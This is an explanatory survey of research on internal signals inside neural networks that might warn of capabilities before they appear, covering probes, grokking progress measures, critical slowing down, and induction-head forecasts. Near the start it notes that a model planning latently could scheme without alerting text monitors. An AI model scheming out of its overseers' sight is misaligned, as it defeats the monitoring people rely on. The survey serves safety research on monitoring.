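# Internal representations as early warning of long-horizon AI capabilities

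## What an internal early warning would be

An internal early warning is a sign inside a neural network that it is about to gain an ability its outputs do not yet show. AI developers mostly learn what a model can do by scoring it on tasks. These tests detect an ability only once the model has it, and a single ability can appear abruptly even while the model's average performance improves smoothly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that if a little more training can bring a new capability, testing a half-trained model gives limited assurance about the safety of the finished one.

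Long-horizon capabilities are abilities to reach goals that need many dependent steps. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model could scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its text if it plans without writing the plan down.

### Activations, checkpoints and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before and computes a new list using the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and produces a new list at every layer for every token. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which researchers can run later. An internal signal is any quantity researchers compute from activations, weights or the network's error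 on individual examples, as opposed to a score on its outputs.

The simplest way to get such a signal is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input:

p = sigmoid(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of the same length, b is a single number, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result, p, is the probe's estimate of the probability that some statement is true.

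Suppose a network steers a figure through a maze, and a researcher wants to predict whether the figure will turn left two moves from now. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the layer in this example has three. The researcher records the activations at many positions and labels each set with what the figure did two moves later. She then adjusts w and b, leaving the network's own weights unchanged, until p is high for the left turns and low for the rest. Suppose the result is w = (1.5, −0.5, 1) and b = −2. At a new position with a = (2, −1, 0.5), w·a + b is 2 and p is about 0.88. At another with a = (0, 1, 0.5), w·a + b is −2 and p is about 0.12.

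If the probe's accuracy is above chance on positions it was not trained on, the coming turn is decodable from that layer. Barez and colleagues also recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels and counting only the amount by which the original probe's accuracy exceeds that of the random-label probe.

### Look-ahead, planning and agentic competence

Look-ahead means computing future moves or states to choose the present move. A chess program that gives up its queen and delivers mate three moves later may have looked ahead, or it may have memorised the pattern. Both can produce the same moves, which is one reason to look for evidence in the program's internal representations.

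Hanna and Ameisen describe strategic planning as reasoning about which actions to take, and in which order, to achieve a goal. It shows in behaviour as steps that make sense only in light of something later. For example, a puzzle player may leave the nearest box alone because pushing it now would block the corridor. Language models can do something similar without writing out a plan. Hanna and Ameisen call this latent planning and set two conditions for it. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit. Given the opening "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that already represents "accountant" should write "an" rather than "a".

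Agentic competence is the ability to complete a long task, such as repairing software over hundreds of actions, with nobody checking each action. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. The typical failures it lists suggest that a competent agent would keep track of earlier decisions, finish a job before declaring it done, and stick to the goal. The usual measure of competence is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability.

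### Three clocks

A signal is early relative to some later event, and the literature uses at least three such comparisons. The first is within a single output, where a probe detects information while the model processes a prompt, some tokens before the model produces the matching words. The second is within a single training run, where a structure appears at one checkpoint and the behaviour at a later one. The third is across model sizes or generations, where a small or old model may contain parts of a mechanism but still fail a task that a larger or newer model passes.

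The phrase "early warning" is often used for predictions about a single output. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, at the last token of the prompt. The model had to explain its reasoning before choosing an answer, and the probe predicted that choice before the model had written a word. Ashok and May used the probe's prediction only when its confidence was above a level at which it had been right at least 90% of the time on separate examples. Otherwise the model wrote out its reasoning as usual. Across 27 text classification datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4%.

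They then built what they call early warning systems for other behaviours. These probes predicted whether the model would decline to answer, break a required format, or give a low-confidence answer. On one set of harmful and harmless requests, the probes gave confident predictions about refusal in 83% of cases, and over 90% of those predictions were right. But they did little better than chance at predicting wrong answers, and somewhat worse on prompts that drew longer outputs, though that correlation was weak.

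These results are useful, but they do not forecast a capability. The probe predicts which of the model's existing behaviours a given prompt will bring out; the model could already refuse, and could already answer the questions it answered. The method is also hard to extend to new capabilities, because the probe learns from labelled examples of the behaviour, often several hundred, and a model that has never shown a capability provides no positive examples.

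Only comparisons over training or across models bear on whether a capability is coming. Measurements within one output can contribute if researchers repeat them at successive checkpoints or model sizes to find when a probe begins to work. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) did this for rhyming couplets. The researchers trained probes to read the second line's rhyme word from activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. They compared these results with probes at the first token of the new line to test whether the line break was special. In Google's Gemma-3 family, the line break's advantage in probe accuracy grew from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, the advantage became clear only in the largest models. On that evidence alone, planning ahead for a rhyme would seem to arrive with size in all three families.

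### Decodable is not the same as used

Ma and Rui tested that interpretation, and it failed for most of the models. They replaced the activations at the line break with those from a run whose first line called for a different rhyme. If the model relies on what is stored there, its second line should switch to the other rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B it did so in up to 63% of samples, a rough estimate based on five pairs of prompts. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models the swap did almost nothing, while the same swap at the rhyme word itself worked well. Those models get the rhyme from the rhyme word when they need it and hardly use the copy at the line break, even though it can be decoded.

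A procedure of this kind tests causation by changing an internal representation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Another version removes information instead of swapping it. It replaces the activations a with a − (a·w / ‖w‖²)w, which deletes their component along the probe's direction w, and then measures how much performance drops. Barez and colleagues warn that the two possible results are not equally informative. A large drop suggests that the information mattered, provided the deletion removed nothing else, but no drop may only mean that the network holds a second copy of the information.

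Probes can read information that a network does not use, sometimes because the variable is easy to predict. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could read many future tokens from its activations without the model planning anything. In other cases, the activations contain the information, but the model's output contradicts it. According to *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe on gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, identified the correct item from the prompt on 73% of the trials in which the model chose a wrong one.

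A signal can be useful without being part of the mechanism that produces a capability. A barometer helps predict storms without causing them, but we trust it because its readings have been checked against many past storms. No such record exists for a capability that no model has yet shown, so the main reason to think the signal is related to the capability is evidence that the network uses the representation.

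### Before, with or without

Here, "the event" means the first time a model crosses a fixed behavioural threshold for a capability. An internal signal can appear before the event, at the same time, or without the event happening.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gives an example of a signal that comes before the capability. In an early checkpoint of OLMo-2, an open language model, a component that attends to the previous token had already formed, but the model could not yet continue repeated text, an ability that depends on that component. A signal that comes at the same time as the capability is a nowcast, which may be perfectly accurate and still leave no time to act. Howe found one in small language models. A rule based on the training loss (the model's average prediction error) was as good as the internal component at ranking runs by when the ability would arrive,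 but it typically gave only 50 steps of notice in runs where the ability took more than 5,000 steps to appear.

Internal signals that appear without the behaviour are the hardest for a monitor to use. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) probed six sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints. In every size, the probe could read the target variable almost perfectly by step 1,000 of 143,000. The outputs of the one-billion-parameter model levelled off at about 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those of the 12-billion-parameter model reached 0.91, but only at the end of training. Because the signal was already near its maximum at the first checkpoint in both models, a monitor could not use it to predict which of them would improve, or when.

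### The argument for internal warning

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell whether a few secret positions in a string of bits held an odd or even number of minus ones. The networks did no better than guessing for most of training and then quickly solved the task, but their weights had been moving towards the solution all along. Barak and colleagues proposed looking for progress measures, which are quantities that depend on the state of the weights and predict the time to success. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) also required these measures to be causally linked to the sudden improvement, and found some by working out the algorithm inside a small network. They said they still could not predict when the improvement would come.

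The case for internal warning needs four premises:

1. A capability needs a mechanism inside the network.
2. Parts of the mechanism form before the behaviour shows.
3. Researchers can recognise those parts in advance.
4. The parts seldom appear in networks that never gain the capability.

A part that satisfies the first two premises is a precursor. If all four hold, researchers can watch for precursors during training and raise an alarm with some lead time and few false alarms.

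The premise that a capability needs a mechanism has to mean that the network starts doing something new internally, not just that its outputs come from its weights, which is true of every output. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would reserve the word "emergence" for success at a task combined with new internal representations. Some reported jumps do not meet this standard. Barez and colleagues note that a score that counts only exact answers can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly, although they add that this does not explain every case.

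There is a more serious gap for agents. An agent runs inside a harness, the surrounding software that calls its tools, stores its notes and retries failed steps. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. Examining checkpoints could not have given warning of a capability gained this way, because the weights do not change.

In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the mechanism formed well before test accuracy rose. This may not be typical, because training strengthens what reduces error now, and half a mechanism may reduce it very little. Nanda and colleagues suspect that rough versions of the mechanism's parts exist by chance and make one another slightly more useful, so growth is slow at first and then accelerates as the parts reinforce one another. If they are right, there is an early phase to detect, but its signal will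 be faint.

Recognising the parts in advance is harder than finding them afterwards. Barez and colleagues stress that nearly all the evidence is retrospective. Researchers take apart the finished mechanism and then trace it back through saved checkpoints, which nobody can do for a capability that no model has. Nanda and colleagues sketched three ways round this problem. Researchers might come to understand large models well enough to repeat the analysis on them, use mechanisms from small models as a guide to fragments in large ones, or find measures that don't require humans to understand the mechanism. They thought the second approach relatively plausible, and much of the work on game-playing networks is best understood as a test of it.

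Howe tried to find a counterexample to the last premise, that the parts seldom appear without the capability. He built an artificial language in which attending to the previous token is useful in its own right, and trained ten models that could not gain the ability to continue repeated text. The precursor formed in all ten. Howe then raised the alarm only when a trace of the behaviour also appeared, which removed the false alarms but made the warning partly behavioural. Parts of a planning mechanism may well have other uses too. Hanna and Ameisen observe that the features behind "an accountant" seem simply to represent the word, whether or not the model is planning to use it. A monitor would have to track when such features become active, since their presence in the network shows only that the model can represent the word.

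## Grokking: internal progress while test scores stay flat

Grokking occurs when a neural network memorises its training examples, performs badly on new examples for a long stretch of training, and then learns the general rule fairly suddenly. Researchers can learn almost nothing from test scores during this plateau, because a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalise or may never do so. The tasks are very different from planning, but grokking is the cleanest setting researchers have for checking whether the parts of a mechanism form before the behaviour appears.

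### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low for around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then climbed to nearly 100%. Test loss, which varies smoothly, also fell suddenly, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the jump.

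The finished network solves the problem with rotations. Picture a dial with 113 marks. To add a and b, turn the dial by a marks and then by b more. The circle takes care of the remainder, because a full turn brings the dial back to where it started. The network uses several such dials, and on dial number k each mark is worth an angle of w = 2πk/113. The calculation has four steps:

1. The network represents the inputs as positions on the dial: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
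2. It combines them into the position of the sum, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals 1 if c is right and is smaller otherwise.
4. It adds these scores over all the dials and picks the answer with the highest total.

With only one dial, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network used five dials, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the k = 14 dial, but its total over all five dials, weighted equally, is only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

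The network almost certainly uses these five frequencies. Removing any one of them from its outputs raised the loss significantly, and removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these deletions into two progress measures by repeating them at earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its outputs keep only the key frequencies and a constant term, which shows how well the rotation method would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the outputs keep everything except the key frequencies. Deleting those frequencies barely raises this loss if the network has only memorised its examples, so excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on the rotation method.

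For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised. Excluded loss fell along with training loss, and restricted loss stayed high. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped only in the last phase, from epoch 9,400 to epoch 14,000, which Nanda and colleagues call cleanup. The rotation mechanism was already in place when this phase began. Weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights during training, then removed the memorised answers that had been competing with it.

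Excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss moved, a lead that covered most of the plateau. It would have been an excellent warning if anyone could have calculated it during training. But the calculation needs the five key frequencies, out of 56 candidates, and Nanda and colleagues found them by analysing the network after training. Nobody can say how often excluded loss would raise a false alarm, because a network that never generalises has no finished mechanism from which to take the frequencies.

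The same paper also uses the Gini coefficient, which needs less hindsight because it measures how far a network concentrates on a few frequencies without anyone having to know which ones. The coefficient rose sharply during cleanup, as test loss fell, so much of the lead time seems to have come from knowing which frequencies to look at.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, proposed something simpler still. They track the average distance between the network's representations of neighbouring numbers:

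MED = (1/p) Σ ‖φ(i+1) − φ(i)‖

Here φ(i) is the list of values the network uses to represent the number i, the sum runs over all the numbers, and p is the modulus (113 in the example above). Researchers can compute the measure at any checkpoint without knowing the final mechanism. However, Gu and colleagues report that it changes almost identically to test loss, which makes it a nowcast.

### The measures on another task

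Progress measures should work well on a task whose solution is known beforehand, if hindsight were their only problem. Lin and Wang (2026) study such a task in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*. Their network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 47 and is trained to classify whether they have the same parity (both even or both odd). On a 48-by-48 grid of all possible inputs, the right answers form a checkerboard. Lin and Wang could therefore measure how much of the network's output followed the checkerboard at any checkpoint, without waiting to see what the network eventually learned.

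They tested two classes of progress measure on four runs that showed clear grokking. The first class consisted of restricted and excluded loss, computed using the checkerboard instead of the key frequencies. Restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before ordinary test loss did. Excluded loss kept falling and started to rise only around the jump.

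The second class followed Barak and colleagues. Lin and Wang recorded how far the weights had moved from their starting values, and how strongly the checkerboard appeared in the network's last hidden layer. The distance levelled off early in training. The checkerboard was almost absent until the jump.

Four runs are a small sample, and the result does not rule out earlier progress inside the networks. A network might first compute whether each number is odd and only later combine the two results, in which case a measure of the combined pattern would miss the first step. Still, the conditions were favourable, since the researchers knew the rule, the networks were tiny, and the plateaus lasted thousands of epochs. Excluded loss gave little or no warning here, compared with about 8,000 epochs in modular addition, and restricted loss gave only about 50 epochs.

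Lin and Wang found an earlier change by disturbing the network. At many points along the plateau they copied the network, raised or lowered weight decay slightly for 500 epochs, restored the original setting, and recorded how much sooner or later the copy generalised. Early in the plateau, the size and direction of the disturbance had no consistent relation to the result. Later, the higher they set weight decay, the sooner the copy generalised. In parity matching this relation was present roughly 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed network reached 90% test accuracy. The same pattern appeared in two other tasks, across 70 runs and 239,260 copies in all.

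This is good evidence that something inside the network changes well before its test scores do, but the measurement comes too late to give warning. The effect of a disturbance is how far it shifts the date of the jump in test scores, so researchers can calculate it only after the copies have generalised and the capability has arrived.

Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks on parity matching, and 177 finished with a test accuracy of at least 95%. They ran the disturbance experiment on 30 networks with long plateaus and clean jumps. That selection is reasonable for studying how grokking works, but estimating a false-alarm rate requires runs in which the network memorises the training data but never generalises.

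### Critical slowing down

Ecologists face a similar problem. They would like to know that a lake or a fishery is about to collapse, often without a full account of why. Their standard approach relies on critical slowing down, which Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) review in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*. A system near certain tipping points takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. If λ is the rate at which a disturbance grows, and so is negative in a stable system, the recovery time is:

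τ = 1/|λ|

The recovery time is 2 units when λ is −0.5 and 20 units when λ is −0.05. At the tipping point, λ reaches zero and the system no longer recovers. An observer can see the effects in a series of measurements without knowing anything about the mechanism. Disturbances accumulate, so the variance rises, and each measurement becomes more like the previous one.

Whether a system slows down near a transition depends on the type of transition. In a second-order transition, the system changes continuously, like a magnet gradually losing its magnetism as it heats toward a critical temperature. The old state loses its stability exactly at the transition, and the system slows down near that point. In a first-order transition, the system jumps between two states that can both be stable under the same conditions. Supercooled water, for example, stays liquid below its freezing point until something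 triggers freezing.

A first-order transition gives this kind of warning only if the system gets close to the limit where the old state stops being stable. Random noise can push it over the barrier long before that. The typical waiting time then grows exponentially with the height of the barrier relative to the noise, and the system need not slow down beforehand. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also describe two sources of false alarms. The usual signals can precede gradual changes, and more outside noise raises the variance even if the system is no less stable.

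Researchers have not settled which type of transition grokking is. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) lists work that argues for a first-order transition, work that derives critical behaviour in solvable models, and work that compares grokking to the slow relaxation of glass and denies that it is a phase transition. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the transition is first-order. In its account, the network is stuck in a poor state until the randomness of training on small batches of examples pushes it out, and the logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate (the size of each training step).

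If that is right, a developer could estimate how long the wait is likely to be but should not expect to see critical slowing down before it ends. But it cannot be right for every case, because Nanda et al. and Lin and Wang both used the whole training set for every update, which leaves no noise from small batches, and their networks still grokked.

Some researchers have skipped the question of type and looked for a quantity that changes before the jump. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses the covariance matrix of a network's activations, which records how the activations vary together from one input to another. Let pᵢ be the share of the total variance that lies along the matrix's i-th main direction, and d the number of directions. The signal is then:

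H̃ = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log d

H̃ equals 1 if the variance is spread evenly over all directions and 0 if it all lies in a single direction. According to the paper, grokking occurs after H̃ falls below a threshold. Calculating H̃ adds less than 1% overhead to a training step, so developers could track it throughout training. But the threshold differs from task to task, so nobody would know where to set it for a capability that no network has yet acquired.

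### An alarm from the order of updates

A more demanding test comes from Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, who used a fixed alarm rule and included tasks on which the network never generalised. The signal depends on the order of training updates. Suppose the network takes one training step on batch A and then one on batch B. If the loss has no curvature around the current weights, taking B first leads to the same place. If the loss is curved, the two orders lead to different weights. Xu's commutator defect measures the gap:

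D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB denotes the weights after batch A and then batch B, θ_BA denotes the weights after the reverse order, g_A and g_B are the gradients (the directions in which each batch pushes the weights), and η is the step size. The alarm goes off when D exceeds both 20 and ten times the median of its first three readings.

Xu trained small transformers on six arithmetic operations modulo 97. The models grokked four of the operations, in three runs each, and in all 12 runs the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking. These runs took about 1,900 to 3,400 steps on average to reach 90% test accuracy.

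D still rose to between 30 and 50 times its early value on the other two operations, which never generalised. In the runs that grokked, it eventually rose at least 513-fold, so a higher threshold would separate the two groups, but it would also give a later warning. The two groups' curves overlap at early steps, when a warning would be most useful. Xu concludes that the rise is necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

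The causal evidence is mixed. When Xu confined the updates to the 16 directions that best described the weights' earlier path, none of the 12 networks grokked. Confining them to 16 random directions also prevented grokking, but milder restrictions delayed grokking only when they used the learned directions. When Xu pushed the weights along the directions in which the two orders differed, all 27 networks still grokked at about the usual time.

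In a follow-up, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) applied the same alarm to networks trained on two tasks closer to language. SCAN requires turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and Dyck requires tracking how deeply a string of brackets is nested. The longest lead time was 112,000 steps in a run of 115,000. One SCAN network grokked without setting off the alarm. The run-by-run results for Dyck show an alarm before the jump in all 15 runs that grokked, though the paper elsewhere gives the number as 14.

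Long lead times sound impressive, but they can also mean that an alarm goes off early whatever happens next. The following runs differ only in their random seed within each task:

| Task and learning rate | Alarm (step) | Grokking (step) | Lead time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 800 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 | 14,500 |
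| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 | 2,700 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 | 4,200 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 | 7,300 |

The alarm went off at the same step in two SCAN networks, though one took four times as long as the other to grok. In the three Dyck runs it went off at step 200, about as early as the rule allows, because the rule needs three readings at least 100 steps apart to set its baseline. An alarm that early may be triggered by memorisation, which all these networks go through.

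Xu argues that the warning improves as training gets slower, and fits a power law to support this. For SCAN, the lead time is 0.149 × t^1.18, where t is the step at which the network groks. The formula can't hold when t is above about 39,000, because the lead time would exceed t and the alarm would have to come before training started. It also requires knowing t, which is what a forecaster wants to predict. More simply, the SCAN alarms all came within the first 3,000 steps, and grokking followed anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000.

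### Stages found in hindsight

The local learning coefficient also requires no knowledge of the mechanism. It describes how much a network's current weights can change while barely raising the loss. Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is w². The values of w with a loss below a small number ε cover a range proportional to ε^(1/2), and the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range is proportional to ε^(1/4) and the coefficient is 1/4. The w⁴ loss is flatter near its minimum, so a lower coefficient means that the weights can vary more without raising the loss much. For real networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near the current ones.

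Hoogland and colleagues followed this coefficient through the training of transformers. Barez and colleagues report that its curve changed direction at known stages in the formation of internal structure. These changes help divide a finished training run into stages, but researchers have matched them to events only after training. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition. Even if a developer noticed a change as it happened, she could not tell from the coefficient alone which ability, if any, was about to emerge.

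Barez and colleagues also caution that grokking appears almost exclusively in small, closed problems, and that nobody has shown that its numbers carry over to training large language models. They describe two cases outside such problems where the internal change came first. In one, the parts of a language model that link grammatically related words formed before its score on a grammar test improved. In the other, the components that recall facts formed during a plateau in factual knowledge, which was followed by rapid improvement. In a causal test of the grammar case, suppressing the internal structure during training delayed the ability.

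## Induction heads: a capability whose arrival was forecast

The alarms in the grokking experiments either worked only in hindsight or gave little indication of when the jump would come. Researchers have had more success forecasting a simpler ability, continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Language models do this with components called induction heads. Howe forecast when the ability would develop in individual training runs of small models, gave each forecast a margin of error, and counted false alarms in runs where it could not develop. He could do this because earlier work had explained how induction heads operate and which component they depend on.

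### Two heads that work together

An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. At each token, the head computes a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. Even a small language model such as Pythia-1B has 128 heads, eight in each of its 16 layers.

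If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head predicts B after the next A. Take a story that mentions "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, reaches the word "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token, the mechanism has three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies into each token some information about the token before it. "Dursley" now carries a mark that means "Mrs came just before".
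2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Mrs" matches that mark, so the head attends to "Dursley".
3. The head copies "Dursley" towards the output, which makes it more likely to be the next word.

The second step depends on the first. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the first B and the second A initially share no information, so the query has nothing to match. The previous-token head supplies this shared information, which makes it a precursor in the sense used here, provided it forms first.

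Two studies offer some independent evidence that it does. Hoogland and colleagues tracked attention heads in a small language model. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports that previous-token attention began to rise in a stage between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and that induction heads formed in the next stage, which lasted until step 17,000. In a theoretical study, Muşat and colleagues reduced the mechanism to three adjustable numbers in a simplified two-layer network and proved that these always grow in the same order.

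### An abrupt change early in training

Most of what researchers know about induction heads goes back to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022). They followed 34 transformers through training and tracked in-context learning, meaning how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text. They measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with at least two layers, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 within a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window.

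The change also made some predictions worse. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Models that had started copying earlier text would be expected to show both changes.

An alarm that waited for induction heads to form would be a nowcast, since the heads and the ability arrive together. To get any lead time, a monitor has to watch the part that comes before them. Olsson and colleagues supplied the causal evidence for that part with a small change to the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

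new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, during training. This gives every head a built-in previous-token step. One-layer models, which normally never form induction heads, then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. Barez and colleagues explain why this is stronger evidence than deleting a head from a finished model. Deletion shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation caused the ability.

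Induction heads account for only part of in-context learning. According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), they appear in Pythia models around step 1,000 of 143,000. Another group, function-vector heads, appears around step 16,000, and the models' ability to learn a task from a few examples keeps improving throughout training. A forecast of induction heads therefore predicts when a model will be able to copy, but is much less useful for predicting when it will learn well from examples in general.

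### A forecast made before training starts

The simplest way to predict when induction heads will form uses no internal signal at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with different batch sizes (the number of text sequences in each training step) and context sizes (the length of each sequence in tokens). They dated the formation of induction heads by the point at which attention to the right earlier token began to climb, and fitted this formula:

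U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of training steps before the heads form, B is the batch size and C is the context size. With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch size lowers that to about 2,200. Aoyama and colleagues converted steps into tokens and found a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed times, across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference.

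A developer could use this formula before training begins, which gives the longest possible lead time. But it assumes that the heads will form, and they never did in models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, or in artificial data where a repeated token predicted its successor only 10% of the time. The formula may also not carry over to other kinds of data. Induction heads form sooner with longer contexts in Aoyama and colleagues' models, but in Muşat and colleagues' simplified task the waiting time grows with the square of the context length. To explain a similar conflict with another artificial task, Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context in ordinary text provides more tokens per step and more repetitions to learn from, while in a task that isolates retrieval it mainly adds incorrect positions that the model could attend to.

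The formula also gives the same date to every run with the same settings, though such runs can differ considerably. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia models could complete a repeated sequence, using ten runs at each of five sizes. The runs at each size differed only in their random seeds. The ability arrived at different times in different runs, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

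Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, which seems to contradict Aoyama and colleagues. The two groups may have dated different events. Aoyama and colleagues tracked where a head attends, while Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the correct token became the model's top prediction. Even within a single run, Aoyama and colleagues saw prediction measures improve slightly later than attention measures, so forecasters have to state which event they are predicting.

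### Thirty runs and one precursor

Howe's forecasts are about individual runs. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the seed. In each run he recorded when the previous-token head formed and when the model became able to continue repeated sequences. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, where 1 would mean that ordering the runs by either time gave the same order. The head typically formed 975 steps before the ability appeared, a lead of about 15% of training.

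The loss rule matched this correlation but gave only 50 steps of notice, even though Howe had tuned it to perform as well as it could. If he had reported only the correlation, the two signals would have looked equally good. Anyone can rank runs perfectly by waiting for the ability to appear and recording when it does, so a correlation counts as a forecast only when considered with its lead time.

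Howe also gave each forecast an interval using conformal prediction, which sets the interval's width from the size of the errors in earlier runs without assuming that those errors follow a particular distribution. The intervals contained the event in all 15 runs held back for testing. He then fixed the rule, published it, and trained models under two new configurations. The intervals contained the event in 10 of 10 runs under one and 9 of 10 under the other. The public record of his predictions is the change history of his own code repository, and no outside body held them. Still, because he fixed the rule before these runs existed, he could not have fitted it to their results.

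### Runs built to fail

A forecaster must also avoid false alarms. Ordinary training seldom tests this for induction heads, because nearly every model with two or more layers forms them. Howe therefore built negative runs, in which the capability could not arrive. This can be done by removing from the training data whatever the capability needs, such as repetitions worth copying, or by blocking the mechanism in the architecture.

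In the first artificial language, the next token depended only on the current one. Attending to the previous token was useful mainly as a step towards copying, so the precursor was a reliable sign. Howe designed the language described earlier to make his own rule fail. In it, the next token depended on a pair of tokens, so attending to the previous token was useful in its own right. He needed several attempts to get the difficulty right. One version was impossible to learn, and a previous-token head would not have improved the model's predictions. Another had so much else to learn that induction did not appear before training ended.

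The version that worked gave false alarms in all ten blocked runs, which points to a serious problem for monitoring large language models. Ordinary text gives a model many reasons to attend to the previous word, so real training is more like the trap than the language in which the simple alarm worked.

Howe then required a trace of behaviour alongside the precursor, using a graded measure that can begin to change before the model passes the test. The combined alarm did not go off in any of the 33 negative runs across the two languages, though with that many runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. In the trap language, the combined alarm also ranked the successful runs in exactly the order in which they gained the ability.

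In Howe's results, the internal and behavioural signals each gave false alarms on their own under some conditions, so both contribute to the combined alarm. The internal signal shows that a necessary part is in place, and the behavioural signal shows that the model has begun to use it for copying. The need for a behavioural signal is a limitation for dangerous capabilities, because it requires a test that would detect the first traces of a capability, and a developer may not have one for a capability nobody has seen.

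### From a fixed offset to a ratio

At first, Howe's rule predicted that the capability would arrive a fixed number of steps after the precursor. The rule held in both blind trials, and he then tried to find out why the gap was about 975 steps. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Either change would stretch a gap of 975 steps to roughly 2,200 or 2,300, so the old rule would predict the capability more than 1,200 steps too early. Predicting it too late would be worse, because if a new recipe made training faster, the capability would arrive while the developer still thought there was time.

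The blind trials had succeeded because the new configurations happened to leave the overall pace of learning unchanged. When Howe looked at 80 runs with different settings and both languages, he found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event. The median was 0.843, and the range was 0.739 to 0.898. Dividing 1 by these numbers turns them into a forecast:

event time ≈ 1.19 × alarm time, with a range of 1.11 to 1.36

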